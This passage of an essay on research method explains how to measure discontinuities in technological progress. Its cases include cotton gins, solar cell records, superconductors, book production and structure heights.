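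Magee and colleagues also called for less ambiguous ways of choosing both the unit of analysis and the metrics within it. Their unit is the technological domain, a field such as batteries or magnetic data storage, rather than a single product or company. *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016) summarises their rule for metrics. The researcher combines the outputs that matter to the technology's users with a resource those users have to economise on, so that the metric rises as the technology improves.

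This rule would exclude the number of cotton gins in use, which is not an output of the machine, and the record size of a ship, which does not account for the ship's cost. An air force has to economise on both weight and money, so the rule allows both energy per kilogram and energy per dollar as good metrics for nuclear weapons, and does not settle the argument about them. A stricter rule would use the same resource every time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) did this by comparing many technologies on the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, although they warn that a unit can change over time and that buyers may come to care more or less about cost.

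### Results by type of metric

Some types of metric may jump more often than others. AI Impacts also divided its metrics by subject. "Technical" metrics concern basic physical quantities, and "product" metrics concern goods and services that people can use. Most of the 38 trends fell into three combinations of categories.

| Type of metric | Trends | With a jump of at least 10 years | With a jump of at least 100 years |
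|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Large jumps appeared in more than two-thirds of the product features and in none of the product performance proxies. This fits Grace's 2015 guess that progress becomes more continuous as the metric gets closer to what people care about.

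She offered two possible reasons. One is that people carry out a project as soon as it is worth its cost. If every possible project gets slightly cheaper each year, a project that is a bargain this year would have been a reasonable deal last year, and somebody would have done it then. New technologies could still be suddenly much better, but only if they were also very expensive. The atomic bomb doesn't fit this explanation, though it seems to. A few years before the bomb, even most physicists thought it impossible, so nobody had been waiting for its price to fall.

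Her other reason is that people search hard for ways to improve the things they care about, and there are plenty of small improvements to find. The nuclear case gives this some support, since armies cared about the cost of explosives and, to a lesser extent, their weight.

Another reason to expect jumps in features is that engineers can sacrifice everything else for them. In 1919 a modified First World War bomber made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and the speed of passenger travel across the ocean jumped by 351 years of progress. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, explains that to give such a plane enough range, its builders had to give up other abilities, such as carrying bombs. Ordinary travellers still crossed by ship. Korzekwa finds that the first version of a major technology almost always has little practical value, with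 nuclear weapons as the clearest exception he knows. He adds that many records for ships and tall structures seem to have been broken mainly because somebody had the money and the desire to build something large.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the table is weak evidence for them because its trends are far from independent. Nine of the 11 trends with a large jump come from just three subjects: four from the height of structures, three from the speed of crossing the Atlantic and two from the size of ships. A single pyramid or voyage produced large jumps in several of these trends at once. If the trends were independent, the contrast between product features and product performance proxies would be unlikely to be chance, since six trends picked at random from those 22 would include none of the 11 only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

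The zero in the table also depends on leaving out two innovations, in 1747 and 1788, that each looked like a jump of more than a thousand years in pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. AI Impacts sensibly excluded them because it suspected that it did not know about earlier machines. But if even one of the jumps was real, the result for performance proxies becomes one in six, and the probability of a contrast at least that strong rises to about 4 per cent.

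The search for likely jumps may also have favoured features, because a jump in height or speed is easy to notice on a graph. Some feature series also cover thousands of years of slow progress, so any later gain equals more years of progress at the earlier rate. Value proxies would be the best test of Grace's guess, but the collection has so few that AI Impacts did not report them as a separate group. For one of them, the cost-effectiveness of explosives, the absence of a measured jump reflects a lack of data as much as any smooth progress.

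Grace's guess therefore remains reasonable but largely untested. Her own example of planes and crews suggests the opposite. The cost of delivering a bomb is closer to what an air force cares about than the cost of its explosive, and the delivery cost may have fallen more abruptly.

### Metrics chosen after the fact

A serious objection is that researchers can choose a metric that gives the result they want. Nuclear weapons, for example, can be presented as a discontinuity in energy per kilogram or as smooth progress in energy per dollar. With enough metrics, almost any invention was a leap on one and an ordinary improvement on another, so either finding alone is weak evidence about whether progress was sudden. Suppose there are ten reasonable metrics for an invention, and each has a one in ten chance of showing a jump at about the right date. If they are independent, there is a 65 per cent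 chance that at least one shows a jump, and it is almost certain that at least one does not. Real metrics for the same machine tend to move together, which lowers the 65 per cent figure, but a researcher can also vary the dates and the group of competitors, as with the Burj Khalifa.

The AI Impacts study is open to this objection because its bounty, as quoted by Discover magazine, covered jumps in "any relevant metric of technological progress". But the group was partly trying to learn how easy large jumps are to find, and a wide search is legitimate for that purpose.

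The most effective protection against a biased choice of metric is to choose it before looking at the data. Koh and Magee came close to this. They used the same three operations for energy that they had developed for information technology, so they could not easily pick metrics to suit the answer. They still had to decide which technologies to include, and leaving out explosives and nuclear reactions affected the result. Researchers studying a historical invention can rarely choose in complete ignorance, because they usually know why it is famous. The next best option is a metric that people at the time had reason to care about. Energy per kilogram meets this standard, since long before 1945 weight limited what a plane or a gun could deliver.

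A researcher can also report several metrics, including those without a jump. The nuclear study does this, so readers can see that the jump was in weight and not clearly in cost. Readers also need to know how many metrics the researcher tried. AI Impacts often started on a metric and then set it aside or gave up, and its table of results leaves out those attempts.

From the start, AI Impacts also ruled out obscure metrics built around a jump, such as one shop's weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street during the period when her household discovered that the shop had the cheapest seltzer. It ruled out metrics that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and avoided close copies of metrics already known to jump. For example, explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to detonate the bomb would jump only because explosive power per gram did.

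These examples are easy to reject, but less extreme ones need judgement. AI Impacts kept a series for the tallest freestanding structure in existence at the time, which is a natural thing to measure. In that series, the spire of Beauvais Cathedral counts as a large discontinuity in 1569, although it was only about 2 metres taller than the previous holder and shorter than the all-time record. The group also kept four closely related series for the height of structures, which is one reason product features dominate its results.

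A known physical cause makes it less likely that a jump is an accident of the metric. A physicist who compared the energy of nuclear and chemical reactions could have expected a huge gain per kilogram without looking at the history of explosives. The history is still needed because physics shows how large a gain is possible, but not whether people will get it all at once. For example, jet engines can drive a car much faster than piston engines can. Yet Grace notes that the first jet cars to beat the old record were not much faster than the cars they replaced.

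## Finding sources and judging whether to believe them

In 1793 Eli Whitney estimated that two people using his new cotton gin could produce 2,500 pounds of fibre a day, or 1,250 pounds each. He estimated that a worker on the foot gin, the pedal-driven machine that most planters then used, produced 25 pounds. Other estimates, made slightly later for improved versions of Whitney's machine, are all below 400 pounds. AI Impacts concluded that he had exaggerated and left his figure out of its record series.

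A record series is unusually sensitive to errors of this kind because it keeps its highest value until something beats it. A figure that is too high can stand as the record for decades and hide real improvements, as Whitney's figure would have hidden other gin-makers' later improvements. An understated figure does little harm if a better one survives from about the same date.

### From measurement to dataset

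Usually someone measures or estimates a historical quantity, someone reports it, other writers repeat the report, and a compiler copies the figure into a table.

A reported figure may come from a measurement under unusual conditions, such as a short trial with the best cotton, or from no measurement at all. The person who first reports it may want to impress a buyer, a court or a patent office. People who repeat a claim then tend to drop its qualifications. For example, AI Impacts writes that most plantations had one of the new gins within five years, and cites the historian John Hebron Moore. But Moore's book is about farming in Mississippi, so his remark that almost every plantation had one by 1800 probably applies only there. Sometimes nobody can find the original source, as with the $25 million price of the Nagasaki bomb.

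Compilers also make copying mistakes. The AI Impacts summary page dates the printing press to 1492, about half a century too late. AI Impacts warns that its collection probably contains many minor errors, given how often it had already found and corrected such errors.

Selection can do more damage than copying, because the conclusion can be wrong even when every figure in a table is right. The marketing researcher Peter Golder found an example while writing a paper on historical method, published in 2000. Thompson (2010) calls the paper seminal in *Golder's historical method in research in marketing*. Marketing experts had long repeated that 19 of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, or 76 per cent, still led them in 1983. In an article for NYU Stern, Golder traces the claim to the magazine *Advertising Age*, which had taken its 1923 leaders from a book by two New York University professors.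 The book covered 100 product types, and the magazine had picked 25 that showed lasting leadership. When Golder followed up the full list, he found that 23 per cent of the leaders still led in 1997 and 28 per cent had failed.

Golder's own figure is less exact than it looks. The professors had asked 1,024 college students to write down the first brand that came to mind for each product, whereas Golder identified the 1997 leaders by market share. A brand could therefore be counted as losing its lead even if it had never led in sales. But the magazine's comparison started from the same survey, so this weakness can't explain the gap between 76 and 23 per cent. Golder had to go back to the 1923 book to find the main error, because comparing textbooks with one another could not have revealed it.

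### Four tests of a source

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, give four questions to ask before accepting a historical claim:

- Competence: could this person have known the correct answer?
- Objectivity: did the person have any reason to give a different one?
- Reliability: do people trust this source to be accurate?
- Corroboration: does a similar source confirm the claim?

Golder and Tellis devised these tests to establish who had first sold each of 50 kinds of product. Earlier researchers had mostly asked the firms themselves, and in one large database 52 per cent of firms described themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis preferred reports written while each market was developing. They found usable information in 450 articles and 125 books, and examined several hundred more that had none.

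One example shows why it matters how close a source is to the event. In the 1960s, *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as a pioneer of restaurant franchising and the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains". A reader today would assume that description referred to McDonald's, and somebody who wrote the history of franchising from present-day memories would probably leave Howard Johnson's out.

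Golder and Tellis found that 47 per cent of the pioneers had failed in the 36 product categories for which they had full data. The pioneers' average market share was 10 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent in the earlier research. Counting only the pioneers that survived raises the average to 19 per cent, so failures that had dropped out of the record account for a good part of the difference. Golder and Tellis found, for example, a light beer that had gone on sale 14 years before Miller Lite, which people often call the first. A record series has the same kind of gap where machines have been forgotten.

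A source has to pass more than one of these tests. Eli Whitney had firsthand knowledge of his cotton gin and understood it better than anyone, but he was also applying for a patent, which gave him a reason to exaggerate what it could do.

Corroboration counts only if the sources are independent. However many textbooks repeated the 76 per cent figure, the evidence for it would still be one magazine article. When an unusual number or phrase appears in several sources, they often share an origin. Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War*, an essay that disputes the Whitney legend, describes a rival gin as "notoriously finicky". The phrase comes from Angela Lakwete's *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003), which is also the main source for the AI Impacts study, so the essay and the study count as one source on that point.

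### The cotton gin

AI Impacts wanted to know how many pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day at each date before and after Whitney's gin. Most of what it found were second-hand or third-hand claims about unspecified observations in the 1700s, many of them from Lakwete's book. The group came to distrust the whole literature. Some writers describe Barclay, a figure in the gin's early history, as a slave, while another describes him as a plantation owner. According to one history, the South produced more cotton in 1870 than in 1860, but production data seem to show that output fell sharply between 1860 and 1880.

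The group sorted the claims into credible and not credible, and calculated jumps only from credible records. It admits that the distinction is unclear, and would not be surprised if some claims it accepted were wrong and some it rejected were right. It kept the rejected claims on its graphs, so readers who disagree can include them.

It dated each figure to the year in which somebody made the claim, because invention dates were hard to find and much of the improvement seems to have come gradually between one named invention and the next. As a result, a figure reported in 1788 may describe a gin that was already twenty years old.

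On this basis, a self-feeding gin that Joseph Eve introduced in 1788 held the record before Whitney, and an improved version of Whitney's gin set the next record in 1795. The improved gin comes out 23 years ahead of trend. Since it appeared seven years after Eve's, it represents about 30 years of progress at the past rate.

Whitney's own gin has no credible figure. Other people copied and improved it almost at once, and the believable estimates all seem to be for their versions. AI Impacts therefore worked out limits. Whitney's original was presumably no better than the improved gin, and it came five years after Eve's. If it made the whole gain, it would have been 30 − 5 = 25 years ahead of trend. If it made half the gain, it would have been 13 years ahead. AI Impacts thinks it probably made at least half, so it settled on 10 to 25 years.

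AI Impacts estimates that output per person was growing by about 4 per cent a year in this period. Going from 400 to 1,250 pounds at that rate takes 29 years, so if the group had accepted Whitney's figure of 1,250 pounds, his gin would have been at least 54 years ahead of trend.

Errors in dates also matter, especially when a discontinuity is small. Changing the date of Whitney's cotton gin by ten years would change its discontinuity by ten years, enough to erase it or nearly double it. A ten-year error makes no practical difference to a jump of a thousand years.

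The two jumps of that size, the foot gin in 1747 and Eve's gin in 1788, are so large mostly because the trend before them was slow. The earliest evidence for a roller gin is a fifth-century Buddhist painting, and the few figures from before 1747 imply growth of about 0.05 per cent a year. At that rate, a gin only 65 per cent better than the last known one represents a thousand years of progress. The machines did have real advantages, since the foot gin left both of the worker's hands free to feed in cotton, and Eve's gin fed itself and ran on animal, wind or water power. The 1747 jump may also include the gains of older gins that left no record, as AI Impacts thinks its search for earlier data very likely missed a lot.

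Whitney's jump is smaller partly because his gin came later, and AI Impacts started a new, faster trend at the fourth point in the series. Against the old trend, the roughly threefold gain between Eve's gin and the improved Whitney gin would also have equaled more than 2,000 years of progress. So we can't conclude from these figures that the foot gin was a greater leap than Whitney's.

According to Commonplace, much of the popular story about Whitney's cotton gin began in a patent suit. In that story, the gin rescued a stagnant southern economy by making short-staple cotton, the kind that grows inland, worth planting. Whitney's business partner, Phineas Miller, argued in court and in public that cotton could never have succeeded in much of the South without the invention. The judge largely agreed and repeated the argument in his decision, so later writers could cite a court for a claim that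 came from a party to the case. The tales of Whitney's boyhood talent come mainly from a memoir that a fellow Yale graduate published seven years after Whitney died.

Lakwete gives a different account, in which planters were already ginning short-staple cotton with foot gins and the cotton industry had been growing without any change in the machine's basic principle. "Continuity, however, marked the history of cotton and the gin in America," she writes. She is well qualified to judge, since her book won the Society for the History of Technology's Edelstein Prize in 2004. But AI Impacts notes that she may not mean the same thing by "continuity" as it does, and an industry can grow smoothly while one of its machines improves abruptly.

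Cotton output provides a check that depends on neither account. Production figures that seem to come from a 1958 history of southern agriculture begin in 1790, and show rapid growth before 1793 that continued at much the same pace afterwards. Export figures go back about ten years further and appear to join up with them if one ignores an unusually low value for 1790. This omission matters because a low value just before Whitney's gin would make the later growth look more sudden. AI Impacts gathered the export data from many sources without vetting them, and relies on them mainly because they roughly agree.

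Output figures are good evidence against the claim that Whitney's gin set off the cotton boom. But even perfect figures would be weak evidence about how much cotton one person could gin in a day, because something other than ginning may have been limiting production, or the benefits may have taken years to reach national totals.

It is just as hard to tell how quickly the new gin spread. Commonplace argues that by 1802, when the United States had become Britain's largest supplier of cotton, Whitney's machine had not yet had time to make much difference. That is doubtful if Moore is right that almost every plantation in Mississippi had one by 1800. But foot gins remained in use until the mid-1860s, which suggests that Whitney's gin was not far better for every purpose. Textile makers complained that it tore the fibres.

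An 1879 report on gins describes extensive trials, which provide the kind of measurement that earlier sources lack. But its figures are usually higher than the older claims for gins of the same name, probably because each type had improved in the meantime, so a figure from 1879 can't be used in place of a missing one for 1793.

### Certified records in solar cells

Researchers who track solar cells have far better sources. A cell's efficiency is the share of the sunlight's energy that it turns into electricity. Since 1993, an international group led by Martin Green has published a list of the highest confirmed efficiencies every six months. *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions for entry.

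The most important requirement for a record solar device is that a recognised test centre has measured it independently. The centre tests it under light of a standard spectrum at 1,000 watts per square metre, with the cell at 25°C. The maker cannot count only the active area, the part of the cell that generates current, because this would overstate the efficiency of a design in which wiring or other inactive parts take up much of the surface. The minimum size is 1 square centimetre for an ordinary record cell, 200 for a small group of connected cells (a submodule) and 800 for a module, the panel that people install. Cells as small as 0.05 square centimetres can go on a separate list of "notable exceptions".

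The latest edition, Version 68 from July 2026, shows why size matters. According to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026), it includes a 28.0 per cent efficient cell made of perovskite, a newer alternative to silicon. The cell measures 0.05 square centimetres, the smallest size allowed. The edition also lists two perovskite modules, one of 0.08 square metres at 22.1 per cent and one of 0.72 square metres at 19.3 per cent. A series that used the larger module one year and the cell the next would show a gain of almost nine percentage points, even if the technology had not improved.

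The way the test centre lights the cell has a smaller effect. The new record for a large silicon cell is 28.1 per cent, measured with the cell's edges masked. The best unmasked result is 27.8 per cent, from a different cell by the same company, LONGi. Masking makes it easier to compare silicon with technologies that testers routinely mask, but Green considers unmasked results more sensible for comparing different designs of silicon cell. A researcher can use either kind of result as long as the whole series uses the same kind.

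The *Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart* tracks record efficiencies for research solar cells back to 1976. The US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), maintains the chart and last updated it in August 2026. An independent, recognised laboratory must confirm each result under standard conditions, and the measured area must be either the whole cell or the part inside a defined opening. But NLR takes no direct responsibility for errors in the chart.

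These rules remove most of the problems with the cotton gin series. Each entry in the tables gives the test centre and the month of the test, so readers don't have to guess the date or judge the maker's honesty. Some uncertainty remains. In Version 66, Green and colleagues list one large silicon cell at 27.4 per cent and a newer one at 27.8, each with a margin of 0.4 points either way, so the ranges overlap. They also mark a few entries that no outside laboratory measured, including an indium phosphide cell that NREL both made and tested.

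Certification is also little help in judging how long a cell will last, because the tables give only the initial performance of the record perovskite cells. The tables appear twice a year, so the latest edition may already be out of date. Version 68 gives a record of 35.2 per cent for cells that combine silicon and perovskite, but pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026) reports a higher one, which LONGi presented on 14 July with a certificate from a European test centre.

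### Superconductors and unverified claims

Superconductor researchers have no comparable certified tables. A new record becomes secure when other laboratories make the material and get the same result.

AI Impacts took the figures for *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* from a chart in the University of Cambridge's online teaching materials and checked most of them against other sources. Until 1986, the record had risen by about 0.41 kelvin a year and was still below 30 kelvin. That year, a compound of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen reached 35 kelvin, 26 years ahead of trend. In 1987, a yttrium compound reached 93 kelvin. At the old rate, the further 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years (58 ÷ 0.41), but it took one year, which gives the 140-year discontinuity.

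Physicists had good reason to doubt both results, because the accepted theory of superconductivity seemed to rule it out above about 30 kelvin. Chu (2026), in *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of HTS*, recalls that the 93-kelvin result went "against all theoretical predictions and prevailing beliefs of the time". Paul Chu led one of the groups that made the discovery, so he has an interest in how people remember it, but the reaction is easy to confirm. Over a thousand physicists heard dozens of presentations on the new materials at a meeting later nicknamed the "Woodstock of Physics". Within months, laboratories around the world had made the compound themselves.

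More recent claims failed this test. In 2020 a group led by Ranga Dias at the University of Rochester reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen became superconducting at 288 kelvin, about 15°C, under more than two million times normal air pressure. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2022. In 2023 the group reported superconductivity at 294 kelvin and a much lower pressure in a compound of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen, and *Nature* retracted that paper within the year. Both papers scored very well on Golder and Tellis's test of reliability because they had passed review at one of the most respected scientific journals, but they lacked corroboration.

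LK-99 is a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. In July 2023 a team in South Korea posted papers online claiming that it was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to about 400 kelvin, well above the boiling point of water. Laboratories in several countries tried to reproduce the result, and within about a month most specialists had concluded that LK-99 was not a superconductor. A copper sulphide impurity explained the sudden drop in electrical resistance that had looked like superconductivity.

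Suppose a researcher had added LK-99 to a series of records at ordinary pressure as soon as the papers appeared. The existing record was 133 kelvin, set in 1993. LK-99's claimed 400 kelvin was 267 kelvin higher, which equals 47 years of progress at the rate of 5.7 kelvin a year that AI Impacts gives for the period after 1986. Only 30 years had passed since the last record, so LK-99 would have been a moderate discontinuity of 17 years.

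A false record creates a false jump in a series and can also hide later, real advances. AZoM's *New Mercury Based Material Achieves Highest Temperature for Zero Resistance* (2026) reports that a mercury compound has beaten a record that had stood for more than 30 years. This advance would not appear in a series that still included LK-99 at 400 kelvin.

*Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors* (Irving, 2026) and *Superconducting Temperature Record Set At Ambient Pressure* (Posch, 2026) also covered a new record at ordinary pressure that summer. If all three articles describe the same result, they count as one source, and only another laboratory's measurement could corroborate it. Posch contrasts the new record with materials that superconduct at room temperature but only under very high pressure. Records at ordinary pressure and at high pressure belong in separate series.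 The rate of 5.7 kelvin a year seems to mix them, since AI Impacts' data end in 2015 with hydrogen sulphide, which reached about 203 kelvin under very high pressure.

Even if the new record holds up, it is not a discontinuity measured against that rate. At 5.7 kelvin a year, the record would have risen from 133 kelvin to 321 kelvin (48°C) in the 33 years to 2026.

### Grading the figures

These cases suggest sorting figures into four grades before calculating anything.

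| Grade | Evidence for the figure | Example | How to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An independent body measured it under stated conditions, or several laboratories reproduced it | Certified solar cells; the 93-kelvin superconductor | Accept it as a record |
| B | Sources that appear to be independent roughly agree, but nobody has checked the originals | US cotton exports in the 1780s | Accept it, and check the originals if it produces a jump |
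| C | One report, or later retellings with no independent support | Most figures for eighteenth-century cotton gins | Calculate the jump with and without it |
| D | Later evidence contradicts it, or its publisher has withdrawn it | Whitney's 1,250 pounds; LK-99 | Leave it out of the record, but list it with the reason |

New claims should go in grade C, however distinguished the laboratory or journal. A genuine record left out for a year or two is easy to add later, but a false one distorts every comparison made before it is removed. How long to wait depends on how hard the work is to repeat. Laboratories settled the question of LK-99 in weeks, but *Nature* took two years to retract the 2020 paper, which described an experiment that few groups could attempt.

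A researcher should never lower a figure's grade just because it is far above the past trend. That would remove the discontinuities the series is meant to reveal, and in 1987 it would have excluded the 93-kelvin superconductor. Whitney's figure fails because other people using improved versions of his machine did not come near it.

Each entry should also record the earliest known source, who made the measurement, what that person stood to gain, and separate dates for the device, the measurement and the report. If someone later learns that a gin reported in 1788 was built in 1770, they can then move that point and recalculate. Most of the checking, like most of the search for missing data, should go to the figures around an apparent jump.

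## Turning scattered reports into a record over time

A set of graded reports is still not a time series. Some reports give a range instead of a single figure, some give only a rough date, and many describe machines that were never the best of their day. AI Impacts aimed to enter the best thing it knew of at each date, and not the best thing possible. Put in working order, its conventions come to four steps:

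1. If a report gives a range, enter the lower end. A result of "10 to 12" becomes 10.
2. If a report gives a span of years, enter the last one. Progress made at some point between 2010 and 2015 goes under 2015.
3. Sort the entries by date and keep the best value for each date.
4. Work forwards from the start and drop every value that does not beat the best one before it.

What remains is the running maximum. Ranges and dates come first because settling them can change which entries are records.

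Suppose six reports survive about a kind of mechanical saw, and the metric is the number of planks it cuts in an hour.

| Saw | Year | Planks per hour | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1800 | 20 | 20 in 1800 |
| B | 1810 | 24 | None, because C was faster that year |
| C | 1810 | 30 | 30 in 1810 |
| D | 1815 | 23 | None, because C still held the record |
| E | Between 1822 and 1830 | 50 to 75 | 50 in 1830 |
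| F | 1832 | 90 | 90 in 1832 |

The record series is 20, 30, 50 and 90 planks an hour. Up to 1830 it grows by one plank an hour each year. Saw F then raises the record by 40 planks an hour in two years. At the past rate that would have taken 40 years, so saw F is 38 years ahead of trend and counts as a moderate discontinuity.

The next table shows the effect of breaking one rule at a time. The past rate is always the average from the first entry to the last entry before the saw in question, as in AI Impacts' calculations.

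| Change | Saw E, years ahead of trend | Saw F, years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38 |
| Enter B for 1810 instead of C | 45 | 38 |
| Keep D, although it did not beat C | 120 | 38 |
| Take the upper end of E's range (75) | 25 | 6 |
| Take the earliest date for E (1822) | 8 | 19 |

Including slow saws distorts the record most. Keeping saw D makes it look as if sawing had improved by only three planks an hour in 15 years, so saw E looks like a large discontinuity even though it was exactly on trend. An honest researcher can easily make this mistake by plotting every report, or by knowing of only one saw from each decade.

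Using the lower end of a range and the latest date is cautious for saw E, the uncertain machine, because it can only make the saw look slower or later than it was. But it can exaggerate the next machine's jump. If saw E really cut 75 planks an hour in 1822, it was 33 years ahead of trend and saw F was four years behind. AI Impacts partly allowed for this by sometimes noting that a higher value was likely and would affect the next point. It is safer to calculate any jump that follows an uncertain entry twice, once with the cautious values and once with the higher speed and earlier date.

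As with Whitney's gin, an uncertain date can decide whether a small jump counts. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*, Egypt's Bent Pyramid was 12 years ahead of trend, but one source dated it to 2605 BC and another to about 2600 BC, so the group ignored the jump.

Researchers should keep dropped reports in a separate list, because later findings can return them to the record. If the figure in report C turned out to be a misprint for 20, saw B would hold the record for 1810, and saw E would be 45 years ahead of trend. Researchers therefore have to rebuild the record from the full list after each correction, instead of changing one point on the graph.

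### Searching the years before a jump

Some gaps in a record matter much more than others. Any record-breaking saw missing between 1800 and 1810 must have cut between 20 and 30 planks an hour, because the known records before and after it set the limits. Adding it would still leave saw F exactly 38 years ahead.

A saw missing from the record for 1831 could have cut from 50 to 90 planks. Suppose a search of old trade papers turns up a saw from that year that cut 80. That saw is then 29 years ahead of trend, and saw F is only four years ahead. The record still shows a jump, but a different machine made it, which refutes a claim that saw F caused it.

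A thorough search could also make the jump disappear. Suppose it finds saws that cut 42 planks an hour in 1820, 50 in 1824, 62 in 1827 and 75 in 1830. Every saw, including F, is then less than seven years ahead of trend, although total progress between 1800 and 1832 is the same.

The years just before a suspected jump deserve most of the search effort. Even a search that finds nothing is useful if the researcher lists the catalogues and years it covered, because readers can then judge how likely it is that the record is missing a machine.

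### Flat stretches and sudden steps

A long flat stretch in a record can mean that nobody improved the technology or that no report of the improvements survives, and it looks the same on a graph either way.

Real plateaus seem to be common. Sood and Tellis found them in their 2005 study of 14 technologies in four markets. They also found that rival technologies might overtake each other more than once or not at all, contrary to the textbook view that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead. They later used data on 36 technologies in seven markets and again described long static periods followed by spurts, for example in gas-discharge lighting.

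This seems to conflict with the steady exponential growth that Koh and Magee found, but Sood and Tellis tracked each technology separately, while Koh and Magee tracked a function, such as storing energy, across successive technologies. One technology may improve while another is on a plateau, so a record that covers all of them tends to have more and smaller steps. A curve fitted to a century of data also smooths over plateaus of a few years.

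A step may only bring a record back to its past trend, in which case it isn't a discontinuity. Sood and Tellis's results are therefore good evidence that technologies often stand still, but weak evidence that they leap ahead of their past trends. The results also give a reason not to fill a gap by drawing a line between two records, since the points on that line are values that nobody reported and perhaps nobody achieved.

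### Book production and the printing press

Johannes Gutenberg developed his printing press in Germany around 1440. Few people doubt that it led to many more books, but it is much harder to show that the increase was sudden, because the best long series gives one figure per century before 1500 and one per half-century afterwards.

The series comes from *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and van Zanden, 2009), which estimated the output of books in western Europe over thirteen centuries. The paper used different methods before and after the invention of printing. For manuscripts, it took a sample of surviving copies and corrected for under-represented places and periods. For printed books, it counted new titles in library catalogues and multiplied by an assumed average print run, which rose from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 in 1500 and 1,000 in 1800.

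Both halves of the series are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* (2020) calls the manuscript estimates "extremely non-robust" because they depend on so many correction factors. The printed figures are somewhat firmer but probably too low. Buringh and van Zanden used cautious estimates of print runs and made no allowance for books that vanished without trace, and Bruni and Pettegree's *Lost Books* reports that many early publications have disappeared altogether. The counts also treat a printed pamphlet of under 50 pages as a title, just like a long book, according to Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century*.

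These errors are too small to cast doubt on the growth itself. Our World in Data quotes Buringh and van Zanden's estimate that western Europe produced some 3 million books in 1550, more than all the manuscripts of the fourteenth century, so yearly output had grown more than a hundredfold in about two centuries. AI Impacts puts the doubling time before the press at 104 years, a rate that would have increased output only about fourfold over the same period.

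The group calculated five jumps of more than ten years from the series:

| Year of the figure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| 900 | 161 |
| 1200 | 134 |
| 1300 | 23 |
| 1500 | 180 |
| 1550 | 138 |

The value for 1500 represents 280 years of progress in a century (180 + 100). With a doubling time of 104 years, that is about a 6.5-fold increase on the century before. But a total for a whole century cannot show when the increase came or how quickly.

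Suppose a small country produces one book a year for a century, and then 600 books in the next. In that second century, output might have stayed at one a year for 50 years and then suddenly jumped to 11, or it might have climbed steadily from one a year to 11. Both histories total 600 books, so a series of century totals would show the same jump for both, although only one contains a sudden change. Yearly figures would show which one happened.

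The jumps in 1500 and 1550 also count some of the same growth twice. AI Impacts describes each value as the output of the previous hundred years, so both values include the books made between 1450 and 1500.

The summary of the AI Impacts study wrongly dates the invention of the press to 1492, which would change how we interpret the series. A press invented in 1492 could have contributed to only eight of the hundred years that the 1500 figure covers, so most of the 180-year jump would need another cause.

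Even a yearly count would measure the invention only indirectly. AI Impacts would have preferred a metric such as pages produced per worker per hour, but found no such data. In the Middle Ages, the number of universities and monasteries and the growth of towns together explain almost 60 per cent of the variation in book production per person. A jump in 900 or 1200 may therefore reflect changes in monasteries more than changes in methods of copying.

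### English book prices

Book prices are closer to the effect people claim for the printing press. The economic historian Gregory Clark collected English prices from 1209 onward, using the records of churches, colleges and other institutions. AI Impacts divided his index of book prices by his index of the cost of living to get the real price of books.

Clark found only 32 price quotes from before 1450, spread over some 240 years, or little more than one a decade. He also notes that the prices vary a lot because he could not control well for the size and quality of the manuscripts. The apparent price of books in a decade could therefore depend on whether its only quote was for a richly decorated Bible or a thin schoolbook.

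The graph has two large drops. The earlier one, around 1350, may reflect the arrival of paper in England as a substitute for parchment, as the economist Timothy Irwin has argued. The later one follows the printing press. The press looks like a discontinuity for a wide range of plausible rates if the past trend starts after the first drop, but it may have continued a long decline if the trend includes that drop. AI Impacts thinks the data are too poor for a firm conclusion.

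Dutch prices show a more abrupt fall. An index of the real price of books stood between about 100 and 120 in the 1460s and 1470s and was down to about 20 by 1485. But the series begins in 1460, so it has no past trend to compare with the fall. In Florence in 1483, the Ripoli Press charged three florins a section to set and print a translation of Plato in 1,025 copies, while a scribe might have charged one florin a section for a single copy. The cost per copy was about 341 times lower. This is very good evidence that printing a large edition was far cheaper than copying it by hand, but, like the Dutch series, it doesn't show how fast the cost of copying had been falling before.

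### Tallest ever or tallest standing

Even with complete and accurate data, a researcher has to decide what counts as a record. The Eiffel Tower, at 300 metres, was about 10,000 years ahead of trend in 1889 if the record is the tallest structure built up to that time, but only 54 years ahead if it is the tallest structure then standing.

The two series differ because several medieval church spires that held the height record later suffered damage, and nobody replaced them with anything as tall. The record for standing structures therefore dropped, and later builders could break it without matching the earlier heights. AI Impacts compiled both series, mostly from Wikipedia lists that it had not checked extensively.

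| Structure | Year | Height (metres) | Years ahead, tallest ever | Years ahead, tallest standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauvais Cathedral | 1569 | 153 | Not a record | 138 |
| St Nikolai, Hamburg | 1874 | 147.3 | Not a record | 224 |
| Rouen Cathedral | 1876 | 151 | Not a record | 307 |
| Washington Monument | 1884 | 169.3 | 106 | Under 10 |
| Eiffel Tower | 1889 | 300 | About 10,000 | 54 |
| Empire State Building | 1931 | 381 | 19 | 19 |

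In the all-time series, the height record rose by only 23 metres in about 4,400 years, from the 146.5 metres of the tallest pyramid to the 169.3 metres of the Washington Monument. The Eiffel Tower then added 131 metres in five years.

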